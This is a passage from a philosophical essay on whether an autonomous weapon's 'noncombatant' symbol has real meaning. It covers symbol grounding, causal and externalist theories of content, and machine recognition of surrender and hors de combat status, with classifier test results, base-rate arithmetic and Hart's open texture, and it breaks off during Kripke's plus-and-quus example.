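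A trained classifier does roughly this filtering, so its symbol has some grounding, while the hand-coded one has none. But noncombatants, unlike horses, have no characteristic look. A roofer and an off-duty fighter mending his roof can produce the same image. Harnad could reply that `NONCOMBATANT` should be a composite symbol, built from simpler ones as "a person who does not belong to the armed forces and is taking no direct part in the fighting". The difficulty is then grounding "belong". People learn what belonging to an army is from uniforms, call-up papers, oaths, pay, desertion and years of talk about all of these, and a camera on a weapon supplies very little of that.

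*How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized in artificial agents* (2015) objects that Harnad's account concerns reference to physical things, which leaves out much of what makes a symbol about something. The paper's example is "tree", which can mean different things to a forester, a genealogist and a computer scientist. Only the forester's tree is a physical object that a camera could detect. Noncombatant status is more like a place in a family tree, since it depends on a person's relations to other people and to institutions.

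Grounding may also be impossible to start. *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems* (Müller 2009) presents a dilemma for the view that the mind is a digital computer. If the mind computes over meaningful symbols, the meaning was there already. If the symbols are meaningless, nothing in the system is yet about anything, so nothing in it could set out to connect symbols to objects. Harnad can answer that the early stages of his account are not symbol manipulation. A weapon can avoid the problem more simply, because its engineers already have minds and can make the connection by choosing the pictures and the marks. The classifier's symbol is then connected to the world, but it owes part of its meaning to the engineers.

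### "Noncombatant" or "person without a visible rifle"

Causal theories start from the idea that thoughts of dogs are about dogs because dogs cause them. On the simplest version, `NONCOMBATANT` would mean noncombatants if noncombatants caused it, which is a problem because other things cause it too.

Suppose the classifier's training set has 10,000 pictures. In 6,000 of them the person has no visible rifle, and in the other 4,000 the person has one. The annotators have marked the first group as noncombatants and the second as combatants, correctly in every case. After training, the network gives the right answer for every picture. In the field it then has to classify a shepherd who carries a rifle against wolves, and a soldier who has left his rifle behind a wall while he eats lunch.

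| Person | Symbol | If it means "noncombatant" | If it means "person without a visible rifle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unarmed farmer, in training | on | right | right |
| Rifleman, in training | off | right | right |
| Shepherd with a rifle | off | wrong | right |
| Soldier at lunch | on | wrong | right |

The network behaves the same way in both columns. It has made two mistakes if its symbol means "noncombatant", one of which could kill the shepherd, but none if the symbol means "person without a visible rifle". Fodor called this the disjunction problem because the alternative meaning can be a disjunction, such as "dog or fox". If a fox in bad light sometimes causes a person to think "dog", a causal theorist has to explain why that thought means "dog" and is sometimes false, rather than meaning "dog or fox" and always being true.

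The simplest causal theory leaves no room for error, since it counts everything that causes a symbol as part of the symbol's meaning. Counting only what causes the symbol under normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view, would allow for mistakes made at dusk or through smoke, but not for a mistake about a soldier eating his lunch in full sunshine.

Fred Dretske proposed that learning determines what a symbol means. Suppose a teacher trains a creature to respond to dogs and not to foxes or stuffed dogs. After the training, the response has the function of indicating dogs, so responding to a fox is a mistake. The hand-coded symbol has no such history. Dretske held that adding machines do not really add, because we do the adding with them, and he would presumably have treated the programmer's routine the same way. The classifier has at least been trained. According to the Stanford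 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his account would apparently allow an artificial system to have real content if it acquired the right history by learning.

Fodor objected that training doesn't settle what the creature has learned. A fox seen on the last day of training would also have set off the response, so the creature might equally have learned "dog or fox". The teacher meant "dog", but Dretske couldn't appeal to that, because he was trying to explain meaning without relying on what anybody means. The classifier's training depends on its annotators in the same way. If the soldier at lunch had been in the training set, the network would at first have classified him as a noncombatant, and training would have adjusted it to match the annotator's label. So the case for calling that classification an error now rests on how the annotators would have labeled him.

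How the annotators would have marked a soldier with no visible weapon depends on their instructions. If the engineers had told them to mark everyone without a visible weapon as a noncombatant, they would have marked the soldier as one, and more training of the same sort would never have separated "noncombatant" from "person without a visible weapon". The file of marks is a column of ones and zeros, and a one means "noncombatant" only because the annotators used it that way. This is a problem for a defender of Dretske who says that the training procedure uses only the file and makes no reference to intentions.

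In Ruth Millikan's theory, which relies on selection, a trait represents whatever explains why it helped its owners to survive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this kind of theory with an imaginary population of rabbits, some of which have neurons that fire at the sight of a dog and make them freeze. These rabbits survive more often and pass the trait on. The neurons also fire at things that merely look like dogs, but on Millikan's reasoning they represent dogs, because dogs are what eat rabbits.

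Engineers also practice selection. They may train fifty networks and keep the one that scores best on a set of test pictures, in which case they kept it because its outputs matched the annotators' labels. If an army used several versions and withdrew each one that led to the deaths of noncombatants, actual noncombatants would help to explain why the remaining version was still in service. There would then be a much stronger case that its symbol means "noncombatant". The same could be true of a hand-coded routine selected in this way.

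Nicholas Agar objected to this kind of reasoning because the best explanation of an animal's success may point to a different content. For the rabbits, that content might be predators with certain characteristics rather than dogs as such. The same objection applies to the army. Suppose that in practice it withdraws only the versions that kill people whose deaths newspapers report. The surviving symbol's function would then be to pick out people whose deaths would cause a scandal. If the weapon shot a hermit whom nobody missed, the theory would not count this as a malfunction.

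Fodor's own solution doesn't appeal to history. Foxes cause dog-thoughts only because dogs do, but dogs would still cause them if foxes didn't, so the thoughts mean "dog". If every farmer in a valley carried a rifle, the classifier would stop labelling the farmers noncombatants, but it would still label the soldier at lunch one. Its response to noncombatants therefore depends on its response to people without visible rifles, so Fodor's test favours "person without a visible rifle" as the label's meaning.

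Critics say that this kind of reasoning would also assign the wrong meanings to human concepts. People respond to a dog by way of patterns on the retina, but nobody thinks that "dog" means a pattern on the retina. The problem is most serious if only one pattern connects dogs with the thought of a dog. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls that case unrealistic, since people also recognise dogs by their bark and in many other ways. The classifier is close to that case, because it identifies noncombatants only by the absence of a rifle.

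No causal theory of meaning has won general agreement, and critics repeatedly object that each one relies on meaning that someone has already supplied. This is less of a problem for a weapon than for a theory of the mind, because the weapon's symbol can mean "noncombatant" because the people who labeled the pictures meant that. But then finding out what the symbol means requires knowing what those people were told to label, which can't be learned from the name of the output.

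### Inferences and borrowed words

According to inferential-role theories, a symbol gets its meaning from its connections with other symbols. A state in a computer might represent kiwis because it is linked to "bird" and "flightless", which have links of their own. The hand-coded `NONCOMBATANT` does better by this standard than the classifier's output, which has no connections until someone programs them. But its role is too small to distinguish noncombatants from friendly troops or museums, since symbols for those would also lead to "do not fire".

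A soldier can infer much more from the word "noncombatant" than that he shouldn't shoot the person. A noncombatant loses his protection if he joins the fighting, it is wrong to use him as a shield, and if he dies somebody should have to explain why. Inferences like these seem to be much of what makes "noncombatant" a moral word and not merely a label for a target to skip. An ontology such as the Naval Postgraduate School's could include many of them.

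Harnad's dictionary is the obvious objection to relying on inferential links alone, because adding entries to a dictionary does not connect it to any farmer. The philosopher Ned Block proposed that meaning depends on both inferential links inside the system and causal links to things outside it. A designer could do something similar by connecting a classifier to a rich ontology, though the causal links would raise the disjunction problem. It is also unclear how many inferences two users of a word must share to mean the same thing by it. A pacifist and a general draw different conclusions from "noncombatant", yet they can argue about the same people. Presumably they need to share only some central inferences, but someone would have to specify which ones.

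Externalists such as Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge hold that meaning depends partly on a speaker's surroundings, including other speakers. Putnam wrote in 1975 that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still referred to elms, because he used it as a member of a community in which other people could tell the two trees apart. Burge's example, from 1979, is a patient who tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the patient accepts the correction. Burge argues that the patient had a false belief about arthritis all along. If the same patient, physically identical, had grown up among people who also used "arthritis" for pains in the thigh, he would have had a different, true belief.

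If a patient can borrow the meaning of a word he only half understands, perhaps a weapon can too. The programmer who typed `NONCOMBATANT` uses the word as military lawyers do and would defer to them about hard cases, and the annotators might do the same. But then the programmer and the annotators are borrowing the meaning, not the weapon. A radio can transmit the order "spare the noncombatants" without belonging to the community that uses the word, and the weapon's hand-coded symbol seems closer to that case than to the patient's.

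The classifier has a slightly better case, because engineers can correct it. If they label the soldier at lunch as a combatant and retrain the network, it will change its answer, much as the patient did. But it would change just as readily if a saboteur altered the labels. The patient accepts his doctor's correction because he thinks the doctor knows what arthritis is, and he might well reject the same correction from his barber. The network has no such standard for accepting corrections. Small children also accept nearly any correction from nearly any adult, though, and we don't conclude that their words mean nothing. Children do grow out of this, but that makes borrowing meaning from others a matter of degree and doesn't rule it out for machines in principle.

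Borrowing a concept successfully would not by itself protect anyone. Burge's patient had the concept of arthritis but wrongly believed he had it in his thigh. A weapon that had borrowed "noncombatant" could likewise shoot the shepherd, but the shot would then be a mistake by the standard of the weapon's own symbol as well as by ours.

### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett rejected the assumption, behind most of these theories, that human thoughts have meaning that does not depend on interpretation. He held that all meaning is derived, including the meaning of our own thoughts. When we say that someone believes something, we are taking what he called the intentional stance, treating them as an agent with beliefs and desires in order to predict what they will do. For him, anything whose behavior can be predicted this way is an intentional system, and there is no further fact about whether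 it really means anything.

By this standard, an observer should attribute to the trained weapon in the lunch case the belief that certain people have no visible rifle. That belief correctly predicts how the weapon will treat both the soldier and the shepherd, whereas a belief that they are noncombatants gives the wrong prediction for both. For the hand-coded weapon, the best attribution is a belief about detected weapons and uniforms.

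Searle objected that this sort of view attributes minds to far too many things. The computer scientist John McCarthy had written that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle replied that a theory is refuted if it implies that the piece of metal on the wall has beliefs as people do. He added that if the difference between minds and other things depends on the observer, anyone could treat hurricanes as having minds. A defender of Dennett can answer that the observer is not free to choose, because most attributions of beliefs lead to bad predictions. Talk of beliefs also adds nothing to what an electrician knows about a thermostat, while it may be the only practical way to predict a person. By that measure, both weapons are nearer to the thermostat. An engineer who knows the rule about weapons and uniforms can predict what the weapon that follows it will do without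 attributing beliefs to it.

The stance is useful to a commander because she can check it against what the weapon does. But if the weapon has met only unarmed noncombatants and combatants with rifles, interpreting its symbol as "noncombatant" predicts its behavior no better than interpreting it as "unarmed."

### Stahl's argument from meaning

Bernd Carsten Stahl, in *Information, Ethics, and Computers* (2004), turned the question of meaning into an argument about moral agency. He worked in a centre for computing and social responsibility at De Montfort University in Leicester. He limited himself to cognitivist ethics, the family of theories on which moral statements can be true or false, because he thought a computer would have its best chance there. The argument runs roughly as follows:

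1. To act morally, an agent needs information about the situation, the norms that apply and the likely results.
2. Information is data with meaning.
3. A word's meaning is its use in the language, so an agent can grasp it only by taking part in that use.
4. Computers in their present form do not take part, so they process data without grasping its meaning.
5. Computers in their present form are therefore not moral agents.

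Stahl gives the example of a man who pushes an old lady off the pavement into the road. He may have been saving her from a reckless skater, trying to kill her, or doing what she asked, or a bird may have startled him. Endlessly many facts might matter, and Stahl says that no algorithm can settle in advance which ones do. People can tell because they are in the situation and share a way of life with the others in it.

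The first premise is reasonable as a claim about agency, but it does not cover everything one might want from a weapon. A governor can stop an unlawful shot whether or not it has information in Stahl's sense, though Stahl would not call that acting morally. He notes that a trivial reading of utilitarianism would make even a working water tap moral, and he rejects that use of the word. His conclusion therefore leaves open whether a machine that is not a moral agent might still spare the people it should.

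The definition of information in the second premise comes from textbooks on information systems, and Stahl calls it simplistic. It also excludes Dretske's sense of the word, a relation between states of the world that holds whether or not anyone interprets them. In that sense, the rings in a stump carry information about the tree's age, and the picture of a farmer carries information before anyone has looked at it. Stahl can define the word as he likes, but his definition doesn't show that a reliable causal link is too little for meaning, so the third premise has to show it.

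Stahl takes the third premise from Ludwig Wittgenstein, and it fits the vocabulary of war fairly well. Armies, lawyers and aid workers argue about who is taking a direct part in hostilities, and their arguments affect how people use the phrase. Someone who had never joined in might know a definition and still not know how to apply it to an unusual case. But Stahl admits that his requirement is circular, because an agent has to understand moral talk to take part in it and has to take part in it to understand it. Children manage this by growing up among people who talk to them, so the problem can be overcome. Stahl thinks a machine would need a body, emotions, the capacity to learn and something like equal standing with the people it talked to. He gives reasons for the body and the learning, but his case for emotions is weaker.

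Stahl himself says that the fourth premise is a claim about the computers of 2004. His point about relevance is strong against the hand-coded routine. The programmer decided in advance that weapons and uniforms matter, so a white flag cannot change the result. His point is weaker against a trained network, where nobody lists the relevant features beforehand, though the network can find them only in the pictures and only by reference to the marks. People have no advance algorithm for relevance either, so lacking one cannot disqualify the machine.

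Stahl also tied his conclusion to the Moral Turing Test, which Colin Allen and colleagues had proposed in 2000. Under this test, a machine counts as a moral agent if people who question it about morality cannot tell it from a human being more often than chance would allow. Stahl accepted this as a possible criterion but thought it improbable that a computer would pass "any time soon", because it would not understand the situations under discussion. Language models can discuss moral problems at length, which makes that forecast look much more doubtful. If one passed, Stahl would have to either accept that it understood those situations or give up the test. He had himself recognized that the test measures how convincingly a machine talks and gives little evidence of how it would act.

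Neither of the weapons that use `NONCOMBATANT` talks to people or takes part in the arguments by which they decide who counts as a noncombatant. If the third premise is true, Stahl's conclusion therefore holds for both weapons. This would not rule out building a machine that did take part. Stahl grants that ruling that out would require showing that computers will never understand meaning, which he thought would be quite difficult.

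### Derived meaning and what more a symbol needs

If the manufacturer sold the trained network to a prison, the guards could use the same output to mark visitors who have left their weapons at the gate. The symbol would then mean "visitor who may come in", although every number in the network would be the same as before. People can give a symbol this kind of derived meaning by deciding how to use it, and they can take it away just as easily. Searle, Harnad and Dretske agree that a computer's symbols can have derived meaning, and Dennett thinks all meaning is derived.

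Theorists disagree about what more a symbol needs in order to have meaning. Searle says it needs the causal powers of a brain, Harnad says abilities built up from the senses, Dretske says a history of learning, and Stahl says participation in the shared use of a language. The classifier's symbol has the best claim to mean "noncombatant" when its meaning comes from people, such as the annotators and the lawyers they defer to. If a theory leaves those people out and counts only what triggers the symbol, the meaning tends to be "person without a visible rifle".

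## From sensor data to "combatant" and "surrender"

A weapon's sensors produce numbers, and its software has to turn them into a statement such as `COMBATANT(target7)` before an encoded rule can apply. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, suggested one way to do this. Software could count as an enemy soldier every human-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. Here is how a weapon built on that suggestion might process one man, with invented figures:

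| Step | What the software has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Grids of numbers | An infrared image and a radar return |
| Features | Measurements computed from the data | Human-sized heat source; firearm-like reflection 0.3 m away |
| Class score | A number for each class | Combatant 0.91, noncombatant 0.09 |
| Threshold | A limit that people have set | 0.90 |
| Statement | True or false | `COMBATANT(target7)` is true |

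To get the scores, a typical classifier adds up the evidence into one total per class and then converts the totals into positive numbers that sum to 1. If the totals are 2.3 for "combatant" and 0 for "noncombatant", the usual formula gives:

```
combatant score = e^2.3 / (e^2.3 + e^0) = 9.97 / 10.97 = 0.91
```

A combatant score of 0.91 can be read as a 91 per cent probability only if engineers have checked that about 91 of every 100 targets with that score are combatants. The check holds only for conditions like those in which they made it. The scores also sum to 1 whatever the sensors pick up, so even a calf beside a metal gate would get a combatant score.

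The proxy replaces the legal term when the system turns features into a score. The features describe heat and reflected radio waves, but the designers name the score "combatant". In a trained network the replacement happens earlier, when annotators label the pictures, because they can label only what they can judge from a picture. The later steps cannot correct this. A threshold of 0.99 would require a clearer reflection, but a hunter's rifle can produce one. The last step discards the score, so the rule treats a target that scored 0.91 exactly like one that scored 0.999. A proof that the rule works correctly takes the resulting statement as a premise, so it does not show that the statement is true.

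### Why the legal categories are not visible

A man who joins an armed force, except as a medic or chaplain, becomes a combatant and remains one even while he is cooking. His status depends on his role, and a photograph shows at most some signs of that role, such as a uniform.

Whether a civilian is directly participating in hostilities depends on what his actions contribute to the fighting. Two civilians may drive identical lorries towards the front, one carrying bread for a village and the other carrying shells for a gun crew in action. Intention also matters. A woman talking on her phone on a roof may be describing the view to her sister or correcting the aim of a mortar, and a camera above her would record the same picture in either case.

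Whether a soldier is hors de combat depends on circumstances, so two soldiers lying still with their eyes shut may differ in status. Umbrello and Wood (2021) point out in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status* that the law protects a soldier knocked unconscious in the fighting but not one asleep in his barracks.

Human soldiers also have to infer these properties from uniforms, weapons and behaviour, so the fact that a machine cannot see them does not prove that it must classify them badly. But a soldier watching the woman on the roof can connect her call with the mortar rounds that have been landing closer since she climbed up there. A weapon could make the same connection only if it had data about the mortar rounds and its designers had either foreseen the connection or trained the software on enough similar cases.

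### Surrender as a communicative act

Sparrow grants, for the sake of argument, that machines will be able to tell military objects from civilian ones in at least some kinds of warfare, but he thinks they may still fail to recognise surrender. Finding a soldier in a scene is easier than telling that he has dropped his weapon, left cover and put his hands up. The signals also vary between countries and kinds of unit. A tank crew typically turns the turret to the rear, opens the hatches and stands on or beside the tank, while a submarine may surface and fly a white flag with its crew on deck.

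For this reason Sparrow concludes that recognising surrender means recognising an intention, or rather several. A soldier who surrenders intends:

1. to stop fighting and place himself under the enemy's control;
2. to signal this so that the enemy perceives it;
3. to make it negligent or unreasonable for the enemy not to perceive it.

A soldier who drops his rifle and hides in a ditch may intend only to stop fighting. Another may raise one hand a few inches, hoping that the enemy will notice but his own sergeant won't. He is trying to signal, but not to make the signal unmistakable. Sparrow includes the intention to make it unmistakable because surrender is performative, meaning that under the right conditions signalling surrender brings it about, much as saying "I promise" makes a promise. If the soldier sincerely means to stop fighting, his signal turns him from a legitimate target into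 an illegitimate one.

Article 41 protects someone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", so a defender of autonomous weapons might reply that a weapon could respond to the expression and ignore the intention behind it. That would often be enough, since most people with their hands up probably mean to surrender, but it would cause problems when they don't.

Feigned surrender is a standard example of perfidy, the abuse of the laws of war to gain a military advantage. Soldiers raise their hands, wait until the enemy has stopped firing or come into the open, and then shoot. Sparrow holds that attacking people who are making the usual signs of surrender can be legitimate if it is reasonable to conclude that they are faking. A weapon that accepted every signal would be easy to exploit, because enemy soldiers could put their hands up whenever it approached and resume fighting once it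 had gone.

Suppose some men put their hands up, then start shooting as soon as the weapon breaks off its attack. Sparrow thinks the weapon might well recognise this as perfidy. But if the same men put their hands up again, attacking them would require great confidence that both surrenders were tricks. The second could be sincere if, for example, they have run out of ammunition.

Autonomous weapons will probably be unable to take prisoners, so nobody may come to collect men who sincerely surrender to a drone. Sparrow thinks these men would be within their rights to rejoin the war after a reasonable time. Raising their hands and later fighting again can therefore be a crime or a legitimate act, depending on what they intended and how long they waited. He worries that armies might come to regard every surrender to a machine as a trick, which he says would be disastrous.

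None of this makes the task impossible in principle. Sparrow wrote that if humans can recognise surrender, a sufficiently sophisticated machine could too, though he expected the difficulty to last perhaps several decades. Computer vision has improved a good deal since 2015, but detecting raised hands more accurately does little to show whether a surrender is sincere.

How reliably a weapon must recognize surrender depends on the standard. One standard is to match how soldiers actually perform, which is close to what Arkin asks of robots. A stricter one is to match soldiers who make every reasonable effort to find out whether the enemy has surrendered. The strictest is near-perfect recognition, on the ground that people who have surrendered have a right never to be attacked. Sparrow does not choose between them, but he says that someone who cares only about reducing the harm of war should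 accept the first, while someone who thinks the prohibition protects each person's rights should ask for at least the second. That seems right, since a weapon's good average performance does not help a person it wrongly shoots.

### Ways around the problem

Sparrow considers four policies that might remove the need for a weapon to recognise surrender, or at least make surrender easier to recognise. One is to require permission from a human controller. The controller would have to approve every attack, because a weapon that requested approval only in doubtful cases would not request it over a surrender it had failed to detect. A weapon that needed approval for every attack could not attack when communications were down or when events moved too fast for a person to respond, and it would no longer count as autonomous.

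Another policy restricts the weapon's targets or munitions. The weapon might attack only unmanned systems, only units that are firing, or only enemy weapons and not the people using them. Units that are firing have plainly not surrendered, but a weapon limited to them could not attack a unit manoeuvring into position, and troops would soon learn to cease fire when it came near, as the rules allow. Aiming at weapons still endangers people, since a shot at a tank's cannon may kill the crew. Non-lethal munitions are less likely to kill, but people who have surrendered have a right not to be attacked with those either.

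Troops could also carry surrender beacons, which would broadcast an agreed signal. Sparrow finds this plausible for ships, aircraft and armoured units but "wildly implausible" for irregular militias. The system would also require a convention that anyone without an active beacon remained a target, so a soldier whose beacon had broken could not surrender to a machine. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) proposes a similar system, in which beacons or text messages would announce a surrender over a neutral communications channel. It suggests that this might have saved Iraqi lives in the Gulf War, but acknowledges that new laws may be needed to prevent people from exploiting the signals. A beacon removes most of the difficulty of detecting a surrender, but a soldier could still use one to fake surrender.

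Sparrow thinks the most promising approach is to confine the weapons to particular kinds of warfare. In air-to-air combat there is no widely agreed way for an aircraft to surrender, so a weapon would rarely need to recognize it. Warships signal surrender with flags and lights, which machines can already detect and interpret reasonably well. Surrender is hardest to recognize among infantry and irregular forces in a city or a jungle. The policy avoids much of this problem by keeping the weapons out of a great deal of ground combat.

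He then asks when it might be acceptable to use a weapon that cannot reliably recognise surrender. He compares a weapon on a "tight leash" to a torpedo launched by someone who has just checked that the target has not surrendered. If the ship surrenders while the torpedo is on its way, the result is a tragedy but not a war crime. The weapon doesn't need a symbol for surrender, because a person has already made the judgement.

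A weapon on a "long leash" might be an underwater vehicle sent to attack all military shipping in a wide area. Nobody has checked whether a ship it finds has surrendered. If launching the vehicle counts as attacking everything it might strike, the chance of attacking a surrendered ship grows with the number of possible targets, however well the vehicle detects surrender. Sparrow is conflicted about such weapons. A low enough risk might make them acceptable, but it still seems wrong to him to launch something that could strike months later whether or not its target had surrendered.

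### Out of the fight against whom?

Article 41 also protects people who are "in the power of an adverse Party". Umbrello and Wood argue that whether someone is hors de combat depends on what each side can do to the other. In their main case, set in the first Gulf War, a Coalition tank brigade alone in the desert meets Iraqi foot soldiers with rifles. The Iraqis have no visible means of calling for help, and the tank crews are nearly certain that the Iraqis can't harm the tanks. Umbrello and Wood think the Iraqis are arguably hors de combat, even though they are healthy, armed, and have not surrendered.

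If Coalition infantry were beside the tanks, the Iraqis would be even more heavily outmatched, but they could kill some of the infantry, so they would count as part of the fight again. Similarly, an autonomous Reaper drone on its way to another target might have to spare an armed company in the hills below, but it could attack the same company if it were protecting Navy SEALs on the ground from it.

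On this account, the one-place predicate `HorsDeCombat(x)` has the wrong form. It would need to be something like:

```
HorsDeCombat(x, weapon, accompanying_forces, mission)
```

Even a perfect image of the Iraqis would not be enough to answer the question, because the answer depends partly on who is walking beside the tanks. Umbrello and Wood conclude that each kind of autonomous weapon will probably need its own standard, and that commanders must be able to change it during an operation. For instance, forces fighting their way into a city may have to treat armed opponents differently once they control it.

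Umbrello and Wood's reading of the law is open to challenge. Armies have long tried to attack enemies who cannot strike back, and a military train far from the front is a lawful target even if nobody aboard can defend it. Umbrello and Wood concede that they have no direct answer to the train example, and reply only that the law of hors de combat is not fully coherent anyway. They also accept that people may reasonably disagree about when one side is in the other's power, but a programmer would still have to choose one interpretation.

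Even under a narrower reading, the status would not be visible. Whether a wounded man can defend himself depends on whether a grenade is within his reach. Protection can also depend on how someone responds to an order. Umbrello and Wood say that the tank crews could order the Iraqis to throw down their rifles, and that the Iraqis would lose their protection if they refused. A drone that could not give this order would not have their response as evidence.

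### What tests of classifiers have measured

Some recent systems detect weapons without trying to judge anyone's status. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes a detector trained on a single class, "weapon", covering firearms, edged weapons and blunt objects. Its developers reason that in surveillance the presence of a weapon matters, not its exact type. They combined two sources into a collection of 14,336 pictures and kept 2,191 for testing. Because the test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures, even a high score on them would be weak evidence of how well the detector works in a new setting. Accurate detection would also not show what the person holding a weapon was doing with it.

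What counts as a weapon also depends on the dataset. According to *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning* (2026), public datasets mainly show firearms and knives in scenes from outside India, so the developers recorded their own footage of blunt weapons with a smartphone. *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) uses both body pose and the weapon's appearance. Pose could help rule out a pipe leaning against a wall, but it may not distinguish a hunter from a sniper, because both may hold a rifle the same way.

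Publicly available detectors have done poorly on military images. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of these detectors on 3,316 video frames from military sites in France and Norway. They measured average precision, which is high only if a detector finds most objects with few false alarms. A detection counted if the overlap between its box and the true box was at least half of the area the two boxes covered together. The best detector scored about 29 per cent. On a stricter version of the measure, the best scores were above 60 per cent for people who appeared large in the frame, but no detector exceeded 10 per cent on small objects seen from the air.

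These figures understate what a military system could do, because Liezenga and colleagues deliberately used detectors that had not been trained on their military footage. Some errors were also harmless, such as a box that left out a tank's gun barrel. Extra training on civilian drone footage raised one detector's score from 17.5 to 27.1 per cent on aerial views but lowered it from 26.9 to 18.9 per cent on ground views. The test's only classes were "person" and "vehicle", so a soldier and a shepherd would both have counted as "person".

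Changes in conditions can greatly affect a classifier's accuracy, even within one war. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) ran a general-purpose classifier, without special training, on 289 images of military vehicles from three videos filmed in Ukraine. It correctly identified the vehicle type in 81 per cent of the images from one video, 88 per cent from another and 45 per cent from the third. The researchers attribute the variation to video quality. The sample is small, but someone who had seen only the results from the other two videos would have greatly overestimated the classifier's accuracy on the third.

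Training a model on the right targets helps less when the targets are obscured than when they are clear. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) trained the final layer of a general-purpose model on 16 pictures of each of 18 kinds of military vehicle. Its accuracy on clear pictures rose from 55.6 to 88.0 per cent. They then added simulated snow to the pictures, from none to complete coverage, and averaged the results. The model kept 54 per cent of its clear-picture accuracy without this training and 36 per cent with it, which works out to average accuracies of about 30 and 32 per cent. The training therefore raised accuracy by about 32 percentage points on clear pictures, but by only about 2 on average across the snow levels. The simulated snow consisted of small grey dots, and real snow might have a different effect.

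A threshold may also fail to work in new conditions. *A Deployment Study of Identity-Gated Drone Gesture Control* (2026) tested a small indoor drone that obeys hand gestures only after checking the operator's face. With the threshold held fixed, the face check wrongly rejected people 23 times as often on the drone's own video. *UAV-GESTURE* (2019), an earlier dataset of gestures filmed from a moving drone, used aircraft and helicopter handling signals. The people in such studies want the drone to understand them and know which gestures it expects, unlike a frightened soldier trying to surrender to an unfamiliar machine. None of these studies tested whether software can recognise a surrender or tell a combatant from a civilian.

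### When combatants are rare

Even a classifier that correctly identified most combatants and most civilians could be wrong about most of the people it flagged as combatants. Suppose 1,000 people are in view and 20 of them are combatants. If the classifier detects 95 per cent of the combatants and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else, it will flag 19 combatants and 49 civilians.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
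|---|---|---|---|
| Combatants | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Others | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

The classifier is right about 950 of the 1,000 people, so its makers could truthfully claim 95 per cent accuracy. But 49 of the 68 people it flags, or 72 per cent, are not combatants. The wrong flags outnumber the right ones because 5 per cent of the 980 non-combatants is more people than 95 per cent of the 20 combatants.

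Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the weapon would also miss more combatants. For example, it might flag 12 combatants and 5 other people, so that it missed 8 combatants and could still attack 5 people it should spare.

Designers could instead require the classifier to flag a person in two separate images. If the errors in the two images were independent, about 18 combatants and only 2 or 3 others would remain flagged. Independence is realistic for errors caused by a momentary blur. But if the 49 people wrongly flagged in the first image are farmers carrying long tools that look like rifles from above, the second image will probably produce the same errors.

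The result also depends on where the weapon is used. If 500 of the 1,000 people were combatants, the same classifier would flag 475 of them and 25 others, so only 5 per cent of its flags would be wrong. This supports the objection in *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* that critics treat reliability as a simple measure when it depends on the context and the user. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that the usual complaint about weapons that cannot distinguish targets rests on a misunderstanding of the principle of distinction. A commander might respect that principle by using a weapon with a poor classifier only where there are no civilians.

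She would need to know who was there, though, and how long that would stay true. A road that carries only soldiers in the morning may be full of refugees by the afternoon. The classifier's threshold would be the same, but most of the people it flagged could now be refugees.

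## Applying a general rule to a new case

Suppose a weapon's symbols refer to the right things and its sensors detect everything a person could see. The weapon finds a small, driverless tracked robot that carried mortar rounds to an enemy trench at dawn and is now bringing back a wounded man. The weapon has a rule against attacking medical vehicles. The man is protected in his own right because he is out of the fight, but in ten minutes the medics will have lifted him off, and the robot will set out empty to collect the next casualty. May the weapon destroy the robot then?

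It is unclear what the rule requires in this case, because the people who wrote it were probably thinking of ambulances. A better camera would not help, since what the robot is doing is already clear.

### Open texture

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard example of this problem in 1958. A rule forbids vehicles in a public park. It plainly applies to cars, but it is unclear whether it applies to bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. General words like "vehicle" have a core of settled cases and a penumbra of cases where competent speakers can disagree about whether the word applies. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this feature open texture, a term he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann.

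Hart thought that lawmakers could never remove the penumbra, because they cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not fully decided what they want until a case forces them to. No one has to choose between a quiet park and a child's fun until a child arrives with an electric toy car. Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied that the rule can be unclear even in the core. A working army truck that veterans put on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial is certainly a vehicle, but it is hardly what the rule was meant to keep out.

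The first Additional Protocol contains a definition meant to settle cases like the tracked robot's. A medical transport must serve only medical purposes, though it may do so temporarily if it does nothing else throughout that period. An army lorry used only as an ambulance for a month could therefore qualify. The rule's purpose supports arguments both for and against counting a single trip as such a period. Protecting the robot would help the wounded, but it would also let an army protect its ammunition supply by sending casualties back on the same machines.

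A routine that returns true or false for every input has no penumbra of unclear cases. When the weapon encounters the robot, `MEDICAL_VEHICLE(robot)` will have a value, perhaps false because the programmer tested for a red cross and the robot is too small to carry one. The code then settles a case that the human word leaves open, although no one has ever thought about it. Programmers can reduce this difference in extension by adding a third value, "unclear", and making the weapon hold its fire when the routine returns it. But they would still have to specify which cases are unclear, and they cannot list cases they have not foreseen.

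A soldier who met the robot would also have to shoot or not shoot, but she could notice that the rule didn't settle the case, ask what the rule was for, and explain her choice afterwards. The two-valued routine can do none of this, though open texture does not show that every machine must have the same limits.

### Plus and quus

Hart assumed that at least the core is settled. Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule, published in 1953, seem to put even that in doubt. The best-known version of the problem comes from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982).

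Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant another operation, quus:

```
x quus y = x + y   if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5       otherwise
```

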